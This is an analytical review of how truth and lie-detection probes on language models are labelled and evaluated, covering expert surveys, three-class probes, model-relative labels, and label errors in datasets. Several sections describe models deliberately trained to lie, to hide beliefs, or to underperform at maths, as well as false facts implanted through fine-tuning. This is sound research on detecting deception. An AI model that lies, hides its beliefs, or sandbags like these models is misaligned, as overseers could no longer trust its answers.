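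The main drawback of a spread is the work the survey takes. Vickers and colleagues needed thousands of emails for one claim. Comparing claims with published papers takes less work and also gives graded labels. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), human graders read a claim alongside passages from the literature and chose a grade from a scale that included "Strong Agreement" and "Possibly an Agreement". The grade depends on which passages the graders see, so a claim could get the top grade because it matches a few papers that are wrong.

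Where a survey exists, the dataset should store the full distribution of responses and the kind of claim. A researcher can later reduce the distribution to a single number, assign the claim to a third class or exclude it, but can't recover the distribution from any of those. The dataset needs the kind of claim because the distribution doesn't show why people disagree. A split of 70, 20 and 10 percent could come from a dispute about evidence, a vague word or a difference in values.

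### Why 70% agreement is not a 70% probability

A label of 0.7 can be read as a 70% probability that the claim is true only if claims with 70% agreement turn out to be true 70% of the time. Checking this would require a record of old surveys and later outcomes, which nobody seems to have compiled, and there are good reasons to expect a mismatch.

A survey that records only whether experts agree with a claim doesn't measure how sure they are. If 100 geologists each think a claim is 70% likely to be true, they may all answer "agree", which would be recorded as 100% agreement.

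The probability also depends on how the experts formed their opinions. Suppose the volcano claim starts at even odds, and each of the 90 geologists with an opinion has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each "agree" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "disagree" divides them by 1.5. The odds become

1.5^(70 − 20) = 1.5^50

or about 640 million to 1. But if all 90 formed their opinions by reading the same two review articles, one for the claim and one against it, the count would be little evidence either way and the odds would stay close to even. Majority opinion can even point in the wrong direction, as it did among American geologists who dismissed continental drift.

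A vague claim may have no hidden fact that someone could be 70% sure of. If 70% of people agree that Denver is a big city, that percentage reflects how people use the word "big". For a normative claim, the percentage who agree shows how many people support the position.

A dataset can still label a claim 0.7 when about 70% of experts agree with it, but the target is then expert agreement. If the probe later outputs 0.7 for a new claim, this means at most that about 70% of experts would agree with it.

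### A probe with three classes

Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad chose the third class. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, revised in October 2026, they define three labels by how strongly a model's stored knowledge, K, supports a claim φ and its negation ¬φ:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- φ is false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- φ is neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

The thresholds ζ and ξ are numbers above 0 and no greater than 1. If both are 0.9, a claim with support of 0.95 is true. A claim with support of 0.6, whose negation has support of 0.4, is neither true nor false. The same goes for a claim when it and its negation both have support of 0.05, as might happen if the claim is about a town that never appeared in the model's training data.

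Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.05. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject that rule, so their P works more like a measure of evidence. Their definition also puts a claim with strong arguments on both sides in the same class as one the model knows nothing about.

They built three datasets, each with equal or nearly equal numbers of plain and negated statements:

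| Dataset | Source | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | GeoNames | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medicines | DrugBank, a drug database | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
| Words | WordsAPI, a dictionary | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

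All the "neither" claims use invented names. To make town names, a program split real ones into overlapping groups of three letters, counted how often each group followed another, and built new names using the same frequencies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then removed any name that appeared in GeoNames or that a Google search showed to be within a letter or two of a real one. This left 219 of the 500 generated town names.

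Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. Most truth probes read only the last token, but sAwMIL reads every token in the statement and learns which ones matter. It is trained in three steps:

1. A linear classifier learns from whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in each positive example carries the relevant signal.
2. The procedure keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the sentence that decides its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It relabels all the other tokens as negative.
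3. A new linear classifier learns from these individual tokens.

The procedure runs once for each class, giving one probe for true against everything else, one for false and one for neither. A last step rescales their outputs into three scores z and turns these into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_true) + e^(z_false) + e^(z_neither))

Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither would become 67%, 9% and 24%.

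Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words. A probe trained on words scored 0.90 on cities, while one trained on cities scored 0.62 on medicines. They chose the best layer for each result, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

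The "neither" claims in all three datasets contain names made by the same method, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names would transfer from words to cities just as well. Obscure real towns would be a harder test, because their names may be just as unfamiliar but statements about them are still true or false.

### Where two-class probes put invented places

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also used conformal prediction to let two-class probes class a statement as "neither". This method compares a new statement's score with the scores of held-out true and false statements. It rules out a label if the new statement fits it worse than about 90% of the held-out statements with that label. If exactly one label remains, the probe assigns it. If both labels or no labels remain, the statement counts as "neither". In practice, a statement has to score near the boundary between true and false to be classed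 as "neither".

Most of the invented places did not. The table gives results on cities for the probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation.

| Model | True statements called true | False statements called false | Invented: called true | Invented: called false | Invented: called neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 86% | 94% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
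| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 84% | 92% | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 88% | 93% | 30% | 70% | 0% |

Half of the invented statements negate the other half. The probe on Gemma-2-9B classified both "Staakess is in Marbate" and "Staakess is not in Marbate" as false, while the probe on the chat version classified both statements in nearly all such pairs as true. The two probes would look equally good from their results on real cities alone. Because the training data excluded claims that are neither true nor false, the probes' scores for those claims depended on chance features of each model.

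The results were less extreme on some other datasets. With a version of Llama 3 trained further on medical text, the same probe classified 87% of the statements about invented medicines as neither true nor false, but also 22% of the true statements about real ones.

The three-class probes did much better overall, though the comparison isn't quite even, because only their training data included invented names. Much of the improvement seems to come from the third class itself, since an ordinary three-class classifier that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL when tested on last tokens. sAwMIL did better when the probes had to locate the relevant token or transfer to another dataset.

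### Whether true and false are opposites

A two-class linear probe has one direction, with true at one end and false at the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, finds separate directions for "true" and "false", so they could check whether the two are opposites. They measured the effective rank of the pair, which is 1 if both directions lie on one line and 2 if they are equally long and at right angles. The average was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for an ordinary three-class classifier. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis.

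Part of this result could come from the way the directions are trained. In an invented example, true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and neither claims (0, 2). True and false are exact opposites here, since they differ only in the sign of the first number. But a mean-difference probe for true against everything else has to separate true statements from neither claims as well as from false ones, and the same goes for the probe for false:

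w_true = (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1)

w_false = (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1)

The cosine between these directions is −0.38. If the "neither" claims were at (0, 0), halfway between true and false, the directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. The high effective rank is therefore good evidence that invented claims don't lie on the line between true and false, but weaker evidence about how true and false relate to each other.

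Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They stopped each statement just before the deciding word, added a direction to the activation, and measured how much more this affected the correct word than a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.41 for the probe from Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the mean-difference direction. A direction can evidently influence the model's choice of words and still misclassify statements about invented towns.

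A label of 0.5 could still work even if "neither" claims lie off the line. In the example, a probe with w = (1, 0) gives true statements a score of 1, false ones −1 and "neither" claims 0. Training on "neither" claims labelled 0.5 would favour that direction. None of the methods that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared was trained this way, so it remains unclear whether a third class is better than a well-chosen numeric label.

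### Relabelling neither claims as true

Dies and colleagues tested how relabelling the "neither" claims affects a probe's verdicts on ordinary facts. They used the same three datasets and sAwMIL, and added fictional claims and "noise", which was made of random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations.

They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one group, such as the claims with invented names, into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and compared the two probes' classifications of the same held-out true statements. The activations stayed the same, so only the labels could change the result. The new probe could reject a true statement that the old one had accepted, or accept one that the old one had rejected.

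The current version of the study covers 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The percentages are of all true statements tested.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities: newly accepted | Cities: newly rejected | Medicines: newly accepted | Medicines: newly rejected | Words: newly accepted | Words: newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 3.5% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
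| Fictional claims | 2.3% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Noise | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Relabelling the invented names changed 4.3% of the verdicts for cities, 8.6% for medicines and 15.0% for words. In the December 2025 version, which used 16 models, the figures were 4.8%, 12.2% and 40.6%. Adding models can't explain the drop for words, because the total number of changed verdicts fell from 4,018 to 1,890 even though there were more models. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on details of the set-up.

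Dies and colleagues treat newly rejected truths as the more serious kind of instability and conclude that unfamiliar claims often disturb a probe more than familiar fictional ones. The newly rejected truths give little support for this conclusion. Invented names caused more rejections than fictional claims only for medicines, and even there noise (random numbers) caused just as many, so unfamiliarity is probably not the reason.

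The newly accepted true statements fit the conclusion better. The original probe had wrongly rejected 18% of the true word statements. After invented names were relabelled, the probe accepted 60% of these, compared with 21% after noise was relabelled. The original probe had probably learned to treat an unfamiliar name as a sign that a statement isn't true, so it rejected true statements about rare words. Labelling invented names "true" removed that association. It would presumably also make the probe accept more false statements about rare words, which these figures don't cover.

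The choice of probe matters even more than the choice of labels. When Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mean-difference probe, relabelling noise made it reject 32% of the true city statements, 49% of those about medicines and 73% of those about words. They attribute these changes to the probe, not the models. The mean-difference direction depends directly on the average of the "true" class, so a batch of unusual examples can shift it substantially. Researchers who use this probe should be especially careful about what they put in that class.

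Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns among the truths that the sAwMIL probes newly rejected, using Claude Sonnet 4 to describe clusters of similar statements. The clusters included ambiguous place names such as Lima in Ohio, treatments that are only nearly right, and debatable categories, such as whether the Taliban is a religious movement. A model's descriptions are weak evidence, but the examples show that vague and disputed claims can be labeled "true" in a dataset because a dictionary or database lists them.

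### The missing test on disputed science

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as one reason for adding a third class, "neither", to true and false, but every claim they put in that class uses invented names. They describe these claims as stand-ins for missing knowledge and say they still need checking. They suggest using facts from after a model's training cutoff or texts that reflect human uncertainty. Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims for future work.

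Claims about invented towns are a poor substitute for disputed scientific claims. A model's training data contains nothing about the invented town of Staakess, but a great deal about what killed the dinosaurs, including confident statements on both sides. A "neither" probe that has learned to detect unfamiliar names will probably miss that a claim about the extinction is disputed, leaving it to be classified as true or false.

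No published study seems to have trained or tested a truth probe on claims that scientists dispute. The closest is *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026), which studied how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters respond when a user doubts the science of climate change, vaccines or evolution. The public argues about these topics, but the claims Cheon used are settled among scientists.

Cheon's probes distinguished neutral messages about climate change from strongly sceptical ones, with 100% accuracy for Llama and Qwen and 72% for Mistral. The sceptical messages contained extra sentences expressing doubt, so a probe could succeed by detecting that wording. The results don't show how the models represent the scientific claims.

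Researchers could test this directly using claims from several fields that experts have been surveyed about. They would match each contested claim with a settled true claim and a settled false one from the same field, with similar wording and names about equally familiar to the model. They could then apply a "neither" probe trained on invented names. High scores on the contested claims would suggest that ignorance and dispute share a signal. Otherwise, the researchers could train a new probe on contested claims from one field, such as geology, and test it on another, such as nutrition.

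Cheon's topics would be useful as a control. A probe that detects scientific dispute should give a low score to "Human beings evolved from apes", which biologists accept but many other people reject. A high score would suggest that the probe detects public controversy instead.

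## Labels that record what the model itself holds

Even when a claim is settled, its factual label can be wrong about what a particular model represents as true. For instance, if a model's training data never mentioned Bissau, the label "false" for "Bissau is in Congo" is factually correct but doesn't record what the model represents.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the problem in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* as a mismatch between two label distributions. One, G_D, comes from human knowledge and supplies the labels in the dataset. The other, G_M, consists of the labels that the model's own stored knowledge would give. Most probing studies assume that

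G_D = G_M

Where G_D differs from what the model holds, a probe trained on G_D partly learns the labellers' choices instead. Researchers can't easily check the assumption, because they seldom know exactly what a model read in training.

### Why a perfect probe can score 90%

If a model holds the wrong view on 100 of 1,000 correctly labeled claims, a probe that reads the model's stance perfectly will differ from the labels on those 100, so its accuracy will be 90%.

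A poor probe can also score 90%. The table compares the perfect probe with two noisy ones, each of which misreads its target on a random 10% of the claims.

| Probe | Matches the label on the 900 claims the model has right | Matches the label on the 100 claims the model has wrong | Accuracy against world labels | Accuracy against the model's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader of the model's stance | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
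| Noisy reader of the model's stance | 810 | 10 | 82% | 90% |
| Noisy reader of truth | 810 | 90 | 90% | 82% |

World labels alone can't distinguish the probe that reads the model's stance perfectly from the one that reads truth with some noise. The researcher also has to know which 100 claims the model has wrong. A probe that scored 97%, however, would have to match the world labels on at least 70 of those 100 claims, so it couldn't be reading only the model's stance.

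The mismatch also affects training. If the claims that a model gets wrong or never learned are scattered, their world labels act like random label error. If those claims follow a pattern, the probe may learn that pattern. For example, a model might often mistake a country's largest city for its capital. A probe trained on correct labels for those claims could learn to treat "largest city" as a sign of falsehood.

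### Filtering by the model's default belief

The simplest remedy is to drop the claims that the model gets wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues did this with a "default belief" test. They told each model only that it was a helpful assistant, sampled five answers to each question, and discarded the questions it didn't consistently answer correctly. Repetition removes most lucky guesses, because a model choosing at random between yes and no would get all five answers right on only one question in 32.

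They then instructed three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They labeled each answer by whether it agreed with the model's default belief, so the flat-earther's denial that the Earth is round counted as false.

At first, each correct answer came after the neutral prompt and each false answer came after the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate compliance test, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. For instance, if the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

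The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe and its training data | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lie probe based on Marks and Tegmark's data:* true and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| *Honesty-instruction probe:* facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| *Did-You-Lie probe:* the model's replies when asked whether it has just lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
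| *New probe:* true and false statements, plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from obedience. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters. But a probe that passes the tests for known confounders can still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on the compliance test and two others, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

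These results show that a probe can follow the assistant's default belief instead of the character's. They can't show whether the probe follows default belief or truth, because the filter kept only questions on which the two agree. In the example with 1,000 claims, the filter would remove the 100 on which they differ.

### Training a model to hold a known belief

Researchers can also give a model a belief and use that belief to label its statements. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, did this to test lie detectors. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively,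 and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assume that every user is female and others that every user is male, and both groups deny knowing the user's gender when asked. World labels don't help here because the conversation contains no evidence of the user's gender, so the label has to come from what the model assumes.

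Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways:

- They read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and discarded responses in which it showed no clear sign of the belief.
- They tested some of the models on tasks unlike their training data. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6.

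Another kind of model deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. On new maths questions, this plan appeared in its reasoning 94% of the time. Cooney and colleagues don't expect 100% on such tasks, because a model can often give a suitable answer without using the belief.

Two activation probes did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

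| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The AUROCs fell less than the accuracies, so part of the problem was a misplaced boundary. To test whether fine-tuning caused the rest, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender instructions in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe then reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The honesty-instruction probe stayed near chance, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie, whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or a prompt.

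A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, though, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Some of their labels may also be wrong, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer.

### Implanting false facts

The beliefs in those 13 models mostly concern the user or the model's own behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted claims about the world, which are closer to what a truth probe normally reads. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents stated that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The world label for that claim is "false", but the model-relative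 label is "true" if the implant worked. Researchers can therefore create as many claims as they need to test whether a probe tracks truth or the model's stance.

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the model held each claim by checking whether it:

- used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
- kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against it
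- had activations for the claim that resembled those for true statements.

The activation test used a probe trained with world labels on general-knowledge questions and applied it to 24 false claims of varying plausibility that had been implanted in the model. For most of them, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. So although the probe was trained on world labels, its outputs mostly matched what the model held to be true when that differed from the facts.

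This doesn't show that the probe detects deep belief. The probe gave similar results when a persuasive system prompt merely asserted the claim, although models often abandoned such claims when challenged. The probe may also be responding to likelihood, because thousands of documents that repeat a claim make it more probable as text.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to train probes to detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted, which gave them 60 topics. They trained each probe with world labels on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false claims about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

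The two kinds of probe can disagree about the same claim because they were trained on different data. When the training data include implanted falsehoods labeled "false", the probe can use any feature that distinguishes them from other claims, which may not be the model's disbelief. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes used this difference.

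A newer method can change the belief without retraining the model each time. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim before it in a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on the new claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

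To look for hidden disbelief, they translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but rarely when the trained model read one in the tag. Unlike a truth probe, this check doesn't need training on labelled claims.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the tag. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the measure is harder to trust once a model has been trained to score well on it. They also found that models fine-tuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real places and objects from invented ones. Anyone who implants a claim should therefore recheck the model's stance on other claims.

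### When models take back an answer

A model's stance can also depend on what it is doing. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied how often models retract a wrong answer without being asked. In one example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton". Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for instance by giving another city as Clinton's birthplace. They then let the model continue writing after its original answer.

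The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, retracted between 11% and 26% of these wrong answers on one dataset and between 1.5% and 15% on another. Yang and Jia asked whether the models registered the mistake without mentioning it or failed to register it while answering.

Researchers trained probes on 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, using world labels, which record whether each answer is actually correct. On the models' own answers, the probes were poor at predicting which were correct but much better at predicting which the model would retract, with lower scores for retracted answers. The probes apparently tracked the model's stance at that moment, which often differed from both the truth and the model's answer to a separate question.

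The scores predicted retraction much better than the model's uncertainty did, which suggests that they don't merely reflect uncertainty. Interventions also support the link with stance. The models retracted more than 70% of their answers when Yang and Jia pushed the activation at the end of an answer towards "incorrect", and almost none when they pushed it towards "correct".

The push towards "incorrect" didn't make the models better at finding mistakes. In a version where Llama-3.1-8B had to continue its sentence after the answer, it retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of all the answers it retracted were right. Fine-tuning on correct retractions worked better, raising the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted on the first dataset from 26% to 85%. Of the answers it retracted, 78% were wrong. The fine-tuning also brought the probe's scores closer to the truth.

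These results are a problem for the default-belief test. When asked separately, the model rejects the claim that Clinton was born in New York, so the filter would keep it as a claim the model judges correctly. But while giving the answer, the model seems to treat the claim as true. A label taken from one conversation may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

### Objections to model-relative labels

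One objection is that these labels are circular. If a researcher labels claims with the model's answers and trains a probe on those labels, a perfect probe only predicts the answers, so it can't detect when the model answers falsely.

Researchers can partly avoid this by taking labels from a setting where the model has no reason to answer falsely and testing the probe in one where the model does. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with their characters. The approach fails if a model gives the same false answer everywhere. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so they can only build test models whose lies show up somewhere, such as in the written reasoning. With implanted facts, the training documents supply the label, but researchers still have to check from the model's behaviour that the implant worked.

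Filtering also leaves mostly easy claims. Facts that a model gets right five times out of five probably appeared often in its training data, and a probe that works on them may fail on obscure facts. The filter can even remove facts that the model has stored but seldom produces.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this gap on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as

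K = (correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If a question has two correct answers and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and a score that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them gives K = 5/6.

K was on average 40% higher with probes than with the best output-based scores. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A five-sample filter would discard all those questions. However, the probe learned from world labels, so calling its ranking the model's "knowledge" assumes that the probe isn't relying on some other cue.

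A better approach is to keep every claim and give it two labels, one for whether the claim is true and one for whether the model treats it as true. The second label can also be "no consistent stance". A researcher can then train a probe on claims where the labels agree and test it on claims where they differ, including the model's confident errors. This keeps the hard claims in the dataset, but it doesn't make the model's stance on them easier to establish.

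A harder objection to answer is that a model may have no stable stance. Slocum and colleagues' model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so no single label describes the model's stance.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested stability by asking whether one number could predict a model's responses to many prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. Their model assigns each case a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision,

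logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are fitted separately for each prompt. If a = 0 and b = 2, a belief of 0.5 gives "yes" half the time. A belief of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, gives odds of 16 to 1, or "yes" 94% of the time.

For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some prompts predicted responses to other prompts well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a ranking measure similar to AUROC. Adding a second number to describe each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' responses were much less predictable.

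This is good evidence that capable models can have a fairly stable stance across prompts, at least on uncertain questions about particular cases. It is less reassuring for existing probe studies, which mostly use smaller open models. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief can change considerably as the model reasons about a question. A label should therefore be based on several differently worded prompts, and it may apply only to one point in the reasoning.

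### Four standards for a belief-like representation

A probe needs further checks if neither world labels nor a model's answers are fully reliable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something inside a model works like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | How to test it | Does the test need world labels? |
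|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | The representation is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Score the probe on settled claims | Yes |
| *Coherence* | It respects logic and doesn't change with wording | Compare a claim with its negation, paraphrases and combinations with other claims | No |
| *Uniformity* | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Train the probe on one subject and test it on others | Usually |
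| *Use* | The model relies on it to produce its output | Change the activation and see whether behaviour changes as expected | Not necessarily |

**Accuracy** matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to settled claims that the model has probably learned, which excludes claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text, but decided this is usually too hard to judge. They make a possible exception for models trained on specially prepared text because, as in the cake example, a model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may have a belief that is reasonable but wrong.

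Researchers can test a probe's **coherence** on claims whose truth nobody knows. For example, the Milky Way has either an even or an odd number of stars. If a probe outputs 0.8 for "even" and 0.7 for "odd", the two add up to 1.5, so they can't be coherent probabilities. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because other properties, such as "true and commonly believed", can also be coherent.

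**Uniformity** would allow a probe trained on claims about cities to be applied to claims about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein found weak evidence against it in Marks and Tegmark's work, where plain and negated statements about cities had different truth directions. They accept that a better method could probe different places for different claims, as long as it specifies those places in advance. This would accommodate Poulis and colleagues' finding that claims about arithmetic must be probed at a later layer than claims about cities.

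To test **use**, a researcher could change a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Properties other than truth can also pass such a test, as Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction did on Spanish translations.

Yang and Jia's belief direction does well on use, because moving activations along it changed whether models retracted their answers. It also has some uniformity, since a direction found with general-knowledge questions could make a model retract mistakes in arithmetic problems. But retraction gives little evidence about coherence, such as whether the scores for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

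Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. A model's stance on a claim can differ between its own answer and its reply to a separate question, and it can change during the model's reasoning. A model-relative label should therefore record the model version, the prompt and the point in the conversation where the researcher established it.

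## How label quality is measured

A true-or-false label can be wrong even when the truth of the claim is settled. If a probe's outputs differ from 5% of the labels in a dataset, either the probe or the labels could be wrong. To tell which, a researcher needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong and some idea of what the wrong ones have in common, both of which depend on where the labels came from.

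### Errors from databases

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built the medicine statements in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* from DrugBank, whose entries include a short text on what each drug treats. They kept the first sentence of that text and ran two programs on it to pick out disease names. They counted a disease as a correct answer for the drug only if both programs found it. To make a false statement, they drew a disease whose name shared no words with any of the drug's correct answers.

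This procedure treats a disease that is missing from the list as one the drug doesn't treat, even though the list can omit real uses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of lepirudin, which DrugBank describes as preventing blood clots in adults with acute coronary syndromes. They left "coronary syndromes" off the list because only one of the programs recognised it as a disease. The rule about shared words prevents some of the resulting errors, and a random draw will seldom pick a particular missing disease. When it does, two labels can be wrong, because the dataset also contains negated statements. "Lepirudin is indicated for the treatment of coronary syndromes" would be labelled false and its negation true.

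The same procedure can also label false statements as true. One of the paper's examples of a true statement is "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors". But DrugBank's *PR-104* entry lists the drug as investigational, and its description of the drug's use begins "Investigated for". The entry lists three completed phase 1 trials and two later trials that ended early. The programs evidently extracted "tumors" and dropped the words before it.

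Any experimental drug with a similarly worded entry would get the same wrong label. Because the error is systematic, a probe trained on enough such labels could learn to detect whether researchers have ever linked a drug with a disease, instead of whether doctors should use the drug.

### Errors from crowd workers

CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge statements, shows what can happen when people label claims without looking them up. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes its history. Casper and colleagues generated 20,000 statements with GPT-3 in 2023, and people labelled them true, false or neither based on common knowledge. Marks and Tegmark later removed the "neither" statements and enough true ones to balance true and false, leaving 4,450.

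Whether a statement is common knowledge is a different question from whether it is true, and many of the statements are hard to label for either. "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world" is labelled true, but it is a claim about what people believe. "Crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral" is labelled false, but its truth depends on what counts as taking over.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls the statements in CommonClaim "ambiguous, malformed, or controversial". In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 70B's true-or-false judgments matched 98% of the labels on plain statements about topics such as cities, but only 79% on CommonClaim. For Qwen2-72B the figures were 99% and 87%. These gaps make a probe's score on CommonClaim hard to interpret, because a probe that detected truth perfectly might also fall well short of 100%. They don't measure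 the share of wrong labels, since the models make mistakes too and some of the statements may have no right answer.

Other crowd-labelled sets have similar problems. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. *CREAK* (2021), a set of claims written by crowd workers, excluded claims like this. It rejected "Green Day radiates a folksy vibe" as subjective and "It is very fun to be audited" as ambiguous, although the writers had labelled both.

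Asking more people removes only some errors. If each of three people mislabels 10% of claims independently, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of them. If all three believe the same misconception, the majority is wrong about it every time, and so is a majority of 300.

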